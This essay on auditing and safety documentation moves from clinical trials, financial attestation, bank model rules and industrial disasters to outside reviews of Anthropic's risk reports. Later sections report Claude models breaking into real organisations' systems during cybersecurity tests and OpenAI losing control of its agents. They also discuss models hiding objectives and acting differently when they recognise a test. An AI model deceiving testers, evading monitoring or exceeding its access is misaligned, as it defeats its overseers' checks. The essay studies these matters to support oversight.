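The journals' check had limits too. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials and found that researchers had registered only 147 of them before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. In 31 per cent of those 147, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Asking for a registration number got many more researchers to register, and the registry made it possible to compare the plan with the paper, but someone still had to do the comparison.

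### Trial results and the missing fines

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. The FDA, the US drug regulator, can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day from sponsors that don't.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41 per cent of them on time and for 64 per cent by the end of the study. The compliance rate had not improved since July 2018. The FDA had not fined anyone, and it did not issue its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021.

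Many sponsors seem to have missed the deadline because nobody had the job of meeting it. Sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, and the odds of compliance were about three times as high for trials with industry sponsors as for those run by universities and other non-commercial organisations. Fear of bad publicity does not seem to explain most of the delays, since companies arguably have more to lose from a disappointing result than universities do. Small AI companies might also fail to comply because nobody has the job of doing so.

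Some sponsors complied without fines, and reporting seems to have improved over time. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had reported only 13 per cent of an earlier group of trials within a year. The two studies selected trials differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Rules that took effect in 2017 had also made the duty to report clearer.

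Funders, like the journals, could have pressured researchers. They could have refused to pay for new work until the results of earlier trials were public. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health and found that researchers had reported results late or not at all for about half of them. The National Institutes of Health had continued to fund researchers who had not reported.

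Outsiders know far more about missing trial results than about missing bias audits. Sponsors register their trials at the start, so DeVito and colleagues could count the overdue results and name the organisations responsible. New York has no such register. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to one public collection, and that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. An inspector could then check for a missing audit by looking at the software, without first finding out how recruiters use it.

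## What auditors can learn from development records

New York City's bias auditors often had to work with whatever data a client gave them, which limited how good their findings could be. An auditor with fuller access could test the system or check the developer's records of its own tests. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) call these methods direct assessment and indirect verification, respectively. They accept that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping, but argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge how good those tests were.

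Testing also reveals more about the model than about the company. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, think every auditor should at least be able to query an AI system, because the answers undoubtedly come from that system. They concede that auditors can't learn from those answers what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Auditors have to look at a company's records to find out whether it ran the tests it promised.

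Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, brought this idea into AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), borrowing from aerospace, medical devices and finance. They proposed that a company's own auditors follow a product through five stages. The auditors review its purpose and possible harms, then identify who is building it and whom it will affect. Next, they collect the team's documents and test the product. Finally, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on what to fix.

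The documents from all five stages go into what medical device rules call a design history file. Because the team builds the file as it works, the auditors can object while the design can still change. But Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with hypothetical products and did not measure whether it made real ones safer.

### What the records need to contain

Audit-ready records let an outsider check a developer's claims. For a safety test on an AI model, they need to include at least the following.

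| Record | What it should contain | What an auditor could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Where the training and test data came from, and when | The model had seen the test questions during training |
| Versions | The exact model and test software used | The company tested one model and released another |
| Raw results | Every question, answer and score, including failed and abandoned runs | The company published only the run it liked |
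| Test settings | The tools, time and number of attempts the model had | The testers made little effort to find a danger |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the release, when, and what they had read | A manager approved the release before the results arrived |
| Changes | Earlier versions of thresholds and documents | Someone moved the threshold after seeing the score |

The records also need protection from later editing. For each file, a developer can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter. If the developer gives the hash to an outsider on the day of the test, an auditor can check years later that the file is the same. However, a matching hash doesn't prove that the file was accurate. The developer could also run a test five times and register only one result, so it helps to have software number every run in a log that staff can't edit.

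What auditors can learn also depends on how long developers keep their records. The EU requires developers to keep a high-risk system's technical file for ten years, but they have to keep the system's usage logs for only six months, unless other rules require longer. An auditor who came once a year could find half the year's logs gone. New York's RAISE bill, before the governor had it rewritten, would have required developers to keep test records for as long as a model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

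### Checking a claim that a model is safe enough

Suppose a company reports in a system card that its new model scored 45 per cent on a test of laboratory work with viruses. Its framework requires extra safeguards at 65 per cent, so the company concludes that the model is below the danger threshold.

The auditor would start with the threshold. If the change log shows that it was 40 per cent until the week after the first results, the published claim is accurate but badly misleading. Next, the auditor would compare the hashes of the tested and released models, because developers often keep training a model after testing it.

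The raw results might show that the model answered 90 of the 200 questions correctly, got 60 wrong and refused to answer 50. Counting refusals as failures gives 90 ÷ 200, or 45 per cent. Leaving them out gives 90 ÷ 150, or 60 per cent. Counting them as successes, on the assumption that the model could have answered correctly, gives 140 ÷ 200, or 70 per cent, which is over the threshold.

Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6 Astra and counted refusals as successes. That was the cautious option, and OpenAI disclosed it, but the system card did not distinguish it from a purely technical decision. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare companies' choices.

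Test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, also affect the results. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A developer that allowed one attempt would report a much lower success rate than a user who tried five times could get.

The log might also contain an earlier run that scored 68 per cent, which staff discarded, citing a software fault. They may have been right, but the auditor would want to see evidence of the fault and know whether whoever discarded the run had already seen the score. The approval should be dated after the results and name someone who had read them.

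The auditor could confirm all of this and the model could still be dangerous, because the test might use the wrong questions or 65 per cent might be too high. The auditor would have verified the company's claim about the test, not the safety of the model.

### What an auditor's signature adds to company accounts

American financial reporting allows a comparison between companies that only assess themselves and companies that an auditor must also assess. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers to assess their company's financial controls, such as a rule that two people approve each large payment. Since 2004, larger companies have also needed an independent auditor's signed opinion on those controls, called an attestation. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands have never needed one, and later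 changes exempted some bigger companies.

*Internal Controls* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the share of companies correcting their published accounts was generally higher among those exempt from attestation. But these companies are smaller and often have fewer accountants, so they might make more mistakes even with an attestation.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that about 9 per cent of companies exempt from auditor attestation had bad controls but reported good ones. It calculates that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but cost them $719 million in later earnings because problems went unfixed. The exemption also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. Adding the last two figures would overstate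 the loss, since a delayed fall in a share price mostly moves money from buyers to sellers. The lost earnings alone still exceed the saved fees, which favours attestation if the estimate of hidden problems is right.

Other researchers are less favourable. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line when the rules began. Those above it reported their earnings more cautiously, but their audit fees nearly doubled, and on balance the rules reduced the market value of small companies. Companies below the line were then exempt from both the managers' assessment and the attestation, so Iliev measured the combined effect of the two. Kinney and Shepardson (2011) studied small companies when only the managers' assessment became compulsory, and found that it revealed many more control problems at a lower cost than a full attestation.

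The costs have since fallen. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, when they lost their exemption. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 papers and judged the evidence on the law's net benefit inconclusive.

California's SB 53 resembles the managers' assessment, while the yearly audit in Illinois is closer to an attestation. A fee of a few hundred thousand dollars, or even several million, would be trivial to a frontier developer. The 9 per cent estimate suggests that a minority of companies will misjudge or misreport their own controls when nobody checks, though it doesn't measure the share among AI developers. Financial auditors also work from detailed accounting standards, but AI auditors have nothing comparable yet.

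### Model records in American banks

Banks have had to document their mathematical models for longer than AI companies have. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to keep a list of all their models and to document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail. People who had not built the model were supposed to check it. They needed the knowledge to find its faults, a reason to look for them and enough influence to get it changed.

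As with environmental impact statements, the effect of the guidance is hard to measure because it applied to all the large banks at once. Independent checks can also miss problems. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating how much one of its trading units could lose. The bank's reviewers approved it, although it depended on staff copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was.

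The new model cut the unit's estimated risk by about half, and the unit went on to lose about $6.2 billion that year. Bad trades caused the loss, but the model helped hide how risky they were. Investigators later used the bank's records to work out what had gone wrong. If the reviewers had insisted on tracing the calculation before they approved it, they might have found the error in time.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with more flexible guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI, so it offers little direct help with auditing language models.

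### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that independent reviewers check whether AI companies follow their own frameworks. They expected reviews to improve compliance, but warned about cost, leaks and damage to a company's reputation. They described modest, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each part of the process, including who reviews, what the reviewers see and how much they publish.

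The closest thing to an audit so far is the work of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. METR once stressed that it had not meant to claim that it audits anyone, but since October 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on an unredacted draft of the report and other internal material.

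METR has usually agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but disputed the reasons for them. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and it worried that the model might act differently when it recognised a test. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no document written before release could have contained.

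METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went further, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR expected the company to revise the public version in response.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's training and safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

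The three reviewers had read the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that an outsider can learn something important from unpublished documents. But the reviewers relied on that one report, without the logs behind it, and they knew about the weaknesses because Anthropic's own staff had written them down. A less candid company might not have recorded them.

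METR had much more to work with in its next project, a study from 12 August to 29 October of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

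This affected a threshold much like the one in the invented system card. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Preparing for a reviewer can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

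Anthropic examined far more of its own records after an outsider's request exposed a gap in its first search. This is one of the best examples in AI of a review changing what a developer did, though it is a single case and the review was voluntary. The case also shows the value of keeping old transcripts, because nobody could have found the January incident in August if Anthropic had deleted them.

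### What the companies let assessors see and publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that before the latest agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Both have since offered broader access.

Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six of them have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR,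 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| Arrangement | What assessors can see | What the company can do to their reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims | The internal risk report | Veto or redact (it did neither) |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | Internal data and staff interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Redact non-public information |
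| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Even without a veto, a company can withhold a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so and to state its main conclusions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other laboratories move faster. That is a serious concern if faster AI development is itself dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would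 have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

Readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to this kind of arrangement in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a good assessor from a lenient one. Rival companies could also learn from each other's safety methods.

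*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests a compromise in which a company publishes a general summary of how it uses its models internally and gives the sensitive details to auditors and regulators. An auditor could learn, for example, exactly which training systems a model can change without human review.

### Whether any test can show that a model has no hidden aims

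Even with access to every test result, auditors may be unable to settle the most important safety claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes showing that a model can do something from showing that it lacks a hidden objective. One successful attempt can show that a model can write a computer virus. But a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model that has none, so auditors can't use good results to tell the two apart.

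The more often a deceptive model would pass a test, the less a pass should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an honest model always passes. If a deceptive model would pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the auditor's estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would pass 90 per cent of the time because it recognises tests, the estimate falls only to about 4.5 per cent. Nobody knows how often a deceptive frontier model would pass, which is why METR's concern about Claude recognising tests matters.

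Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If deception were rare, however, most flagged answers could be honest. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones.

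Critics reply that aviation and medicine manage serious risks with good testing and a structured safety argument. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this can work for well-defined properties, such as bias or resistance to particular attacks. They doubt that it works for hidden objectives, because engineers understand aircraft failures much better than anyone understands AI failures.

Another objection is that the tools for looking inside models are immature, and a probe that gives the same result twice might still be measuring the wrong thing. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the best argument against their proposal. They would require three kinds of internal evidence that agree, and would test the idea in a voluntary pilot first. If the pilot fails, they think governments should stop asking developers to prove such claims.

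Developers may not need to know a model's aims if they can limit what it can do. They could deny it access to sensitive systems and have a person approve risky actions. An auditor can check those controls by looking in the records for which permissions the model had and whether anyone reviewed the alerts. This seems the most practical answer for now, but it protects people only while the controls work, and OpenAI's loss of control of its agents in July shows that they can fail.

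Development records may also help auditors find hidden objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have one and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't show whether the internals or the training data helped more.

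Vague wording makes auditing harder. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, so producing better evidence should come first. Anthropic has made its argument more precise by dividing it into numbered claims, but the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a claim that certain training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced one kind of misalignment. An auditor could check the evidence for that claim but would struggle to say what result would disprove it.

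### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors, as AI developers will in Illinois.

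Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of the company's research speed, but did accept free use of Anthropic's models. METR gets its money from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. This funding makes it less dependent on any one developer's fees.

Auditors can depend on developers for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. A bank, by contrast, can't send its government examiners away. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks those ties would disqualify many of METR's staff under the rules for accountants. METR's criticisms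 of Anthropic suggest that it has not simply been friendly, but readers can't tell what it might have written without those ties.

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

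Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so they couldn't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements.

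States could pay for AI audits similarly, by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditor themselves. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because few groups can assess a frontier model and many of their staff have worked with the developers or hope to. It would be easier to copy Gujarat's practice of repeating a sample of the auditor's checks, provided the developer had kept the records.

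## When the document takes the place of safety work

Sceptics of mandatory documentation argue that a document can be useless, or even leave people less safe than having none. A regulator can easily check whether a company has a risk analysis, but not whether its product is safe, so the company puts its effort into the analysis. Managers, customers and officials then assume that somebody has dealt with the danger, and stop looking for it themselves.

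Injuries did not fall at California workplaces that only had to add a written safety programme, which fits the milder version of this argument. The stronger version depends on false reassurance, which official inquiries have found contributed to some disasters.

### Why empty procedures can last

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that schools, hospitals and companies adopt the procedures outsiders expect, even when these do little for their work, because they need to be seen as properly run. Following the procedures strictly would often disrupt the work, so organisations keep their daily practice separate and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference. This is the original account of decoupling. It predicts that very different companies will adopt similar documents at about the same time, while their daily work varies as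 much as before.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to other organisations such as hospitals and universities, where auditors often could not judge the work itself. They examined the organisation's internal checks instead, and their reports reassured people but contained little information about quality. If Power is right, auditors will know a company's review process in detail and hardly look at its product. After a failure, people will demand more audits without asking why the earlier ones missed the problem.

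Evidence to the British inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people, fits this account. A former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety document they were auditing was any good (quoted in Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

Courts can also come to accept procedures as proof of compliance. Many American employers responded to vague bans on discrimination by setting up complaints procedures and equal-opportunity offices. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman and colleagues, examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman's theory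 predicts that companies will win cases by showing they have a policy, whether or not it works.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, extended the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that compliance staff and software vendors turn broad privacy duties into assessments, training records and policies, which regulators may then accept as compliance. If he is right, the privacy office's files should grow while engineers go on designing products much as before.

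Facebook is an example of the risk. In December 2015, it learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and reported that the programme's controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017.

Some AI rules also let a company's procedures count in its favour. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they met its documentation and risk-management duties, unless someone showed otherwise. *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that companies comply if they follow officially adopted technical standards. This presumption is reasonable if the standard requires a good test, but much less so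 if a company can meet it by completing paperwork.

Some procedures do change outcomes, however. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined which diversity measures brought more women and Black people into management at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress had the most effect and made the other measures work better, while training and evaluating managers had the least. Employers chose which measures to adopt, so some of the difference may reflect how serious they were about diversity. But the choice of measure should have made little difference if procedures were always decoupled from practice.

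### The Nimrod: readers who did not read

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws that made this possible dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The aircraft had a recent safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

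Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a chain of people who each relied on somebody else. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". These groups overlap, and the hazard of fire from the hot pipe was in both.

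BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was finished and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later rated the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

The decisive failure was signing off an unfinished analysis. A reader could have seen that it was unfinished without special expertise, because BAE Systems had marked the hazards as open in its own reports. The crews and mechanics at the Nimrod's base might also have helped, since they knew how the aircraft behaved in service. But Haddon-Cave found that they had no part in writing the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed.

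Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who start from that belief will treat the analysis as paperwork, and the finished paperwork will seem to confirm their belief. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in this way.

The Nimrod accident therefore only partly supports the sceptics' stronger claim. The fire risk predated the safety case by decades, and the inquiry also blamed budget cuts and constant reorganisation. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. On that view, the ministry needed a better document, and abolishing the requirement would not have removed the hazard from the hot pipe.

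### BP's plan: an approval that tested nothing

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil then flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. BP's government-approved plan for spills in the Gulf was nearly 600 pages long. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, by the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, reports that the plan listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, gave the address of a Japanese shopping site as the link for an equipment supplier, and included nothing on how to stop a blowout in deep water.

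PEER guessed that the mention of walruses came from an old plan for the Arctic. The national commission that investigated the spill traced it to web pages of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Somebody had copied text from those pages without checking whether it applied to the Gulf.

The problem went beyond BP. In the hearing recorded in *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2010), members of Congress compared the plans of five large oil companies. One contractor had written all five, four of them mentioned walruses, and the subcommittee's chairman said 90 per cent of their content was the same. The committee's senior Republican defended the companies' expertise but agreed that a 500-page "cookie-cutter" document was not a solution.

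The error about walruses was harmless. BP made a more serious error when it claimed it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. The actual spill peaked at roughly 60,000 barrels a day, and that was more than BP could handle. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the response capacity described in the industry's plans did not exist.

Here the approval step failed. The commission found that only one agency, the Minerals Management Service, had to approve a plan. The agency sent none of the plans to other agencies for comment and showed its own environmental specialists only a few of the Gulf plans. The public could not read the plans even after approval. The companies also based their analysis on the agency's models of spill risk, so its reviewers were partly checking the agency's own assumptions.

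Any marine biologist could have spotted the walruses in BP's plan. Finding the missing capacity would have been harder, because someone would have had to visit the depots, count the equipment or run a drill. If BP had deleted the walruses out of embarrassment after publication, the plan would have looked more credible but worked no better. The commission recommended both kinds of check, asking for review by the Coast Guard, NOAA and the Environmental Protection Agency, a public comment period, and proof that companies could do what they had promised.

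### The 737 MAX: a design that changed after the analysis

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some manoeuvres.

Boeing first designed its MCAS software to act only at high speed, and only when two kinds of sensor showed an extreme manoeuvre. The software could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and required only one of the two kinds of sensor reading, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

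The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The documents described an earlier, weaker version of the software, so finding the problem required comparing them with the aircraft, not just reading them more carefully. The flight-test staff could have made that comparison, but keeping the safety analysis current was not their job.

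Boeing's failures went beyond poor record-keeping. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the change, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Investigators for the House transportation committee found that when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Even an up-to-date document would have been wrong if it had kept that assumption.

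AI developers are especially prone to this kind of failure because they often keep training a model after testing it. If nobody repeats the tests, even an accurate report will describe an earlier version of the model than the one customers use.

### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Defenders of safety cases blame poor reviewing for these failures. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" if used properly. He recommended shorter ones, written by the organisation itself with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that none remained. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whom Haddon-Cave cites, noticed that organisations often had someone who could build a safety argument but nobody who could challenge it.

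The three disasters are also a biased sample. Public inquiries follow crashes and spills, not the cases where an engineer writing a safety case finds a dangerous pipe and moves it. We can therefore learn from these disasters how documents fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

Still, poor reviewing has persisted. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry heard about bureaucratic safety cases and shallow audits several years before the Nimrod crashed. Britain later set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying, and its audits found that people still did not properly understand how to develop a safety case. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* describes many safety cases as stores of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that the aircraft is safe. If a method works only with excellent reviewers, and organisations repeatedly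 fail to provide them, that counts against the method too.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Instead, she recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave's change of name has the same purpose, but renaming the document won't change much if its author's bonus still depends on the launch.

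The best-known test of safety cases is the British North Sea. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and from 1992 Britain required every offshore installation to have a safety case that the regulator had accepted. Reported leaks of oil and gas fell substantially over the next two decades. But the national database of leaks also began in 1992, so there is no comparable earlier record. Operators had also started fitting emergency valves to pipelines before they had to write safety cases.

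Comparing countries is suggestive too. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reported that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway made operators demonstrate that they were managing risks, while American regulators relied more on detailed rules. But the regions also differed in workforces, unions, inspectors and methods of counting deaths, and most of the deaths came from ordinary accidents, not from disasters like Piper Alpha.

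The evidence is therefore consistent with safety cases helping moderately when a capable regulator reads them and can reject them, but it doesn't prove that they do. There is much less evidence that safety cases help when nobody has to accept them, which is closer to what the American state laws require of AI developers.

### Templates, late documents and text written by AI

An AI company could easily repeat the oil companies' mistake, because a consultant could write a plausible paragraph on each topic that SB 53 requires and sell it to several clients. Shared headings are useful because they remind authors of topics they might forget and let readers compare companies. It becomes a problem when companies also share the answers. A regulator could check for this by comparing documents from different developers, as Congress did with the spill plans. Matching text doesn't prove neglect, since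 two similar models may really have similar risks, but an official could start by asking about the passages that match.

Documents can also come after the decision they are supposed to inform. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card 87 days later. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for severe risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

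Late publication doesn't prove late testing. But once a company has chosen a launch date, the people writing its risk documentation are under pressure to explain why a bad result doesn't matter. Kelly calls such a document an "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that something doesn't quite work, then argue that it is fine because redesigning it would cost too much.

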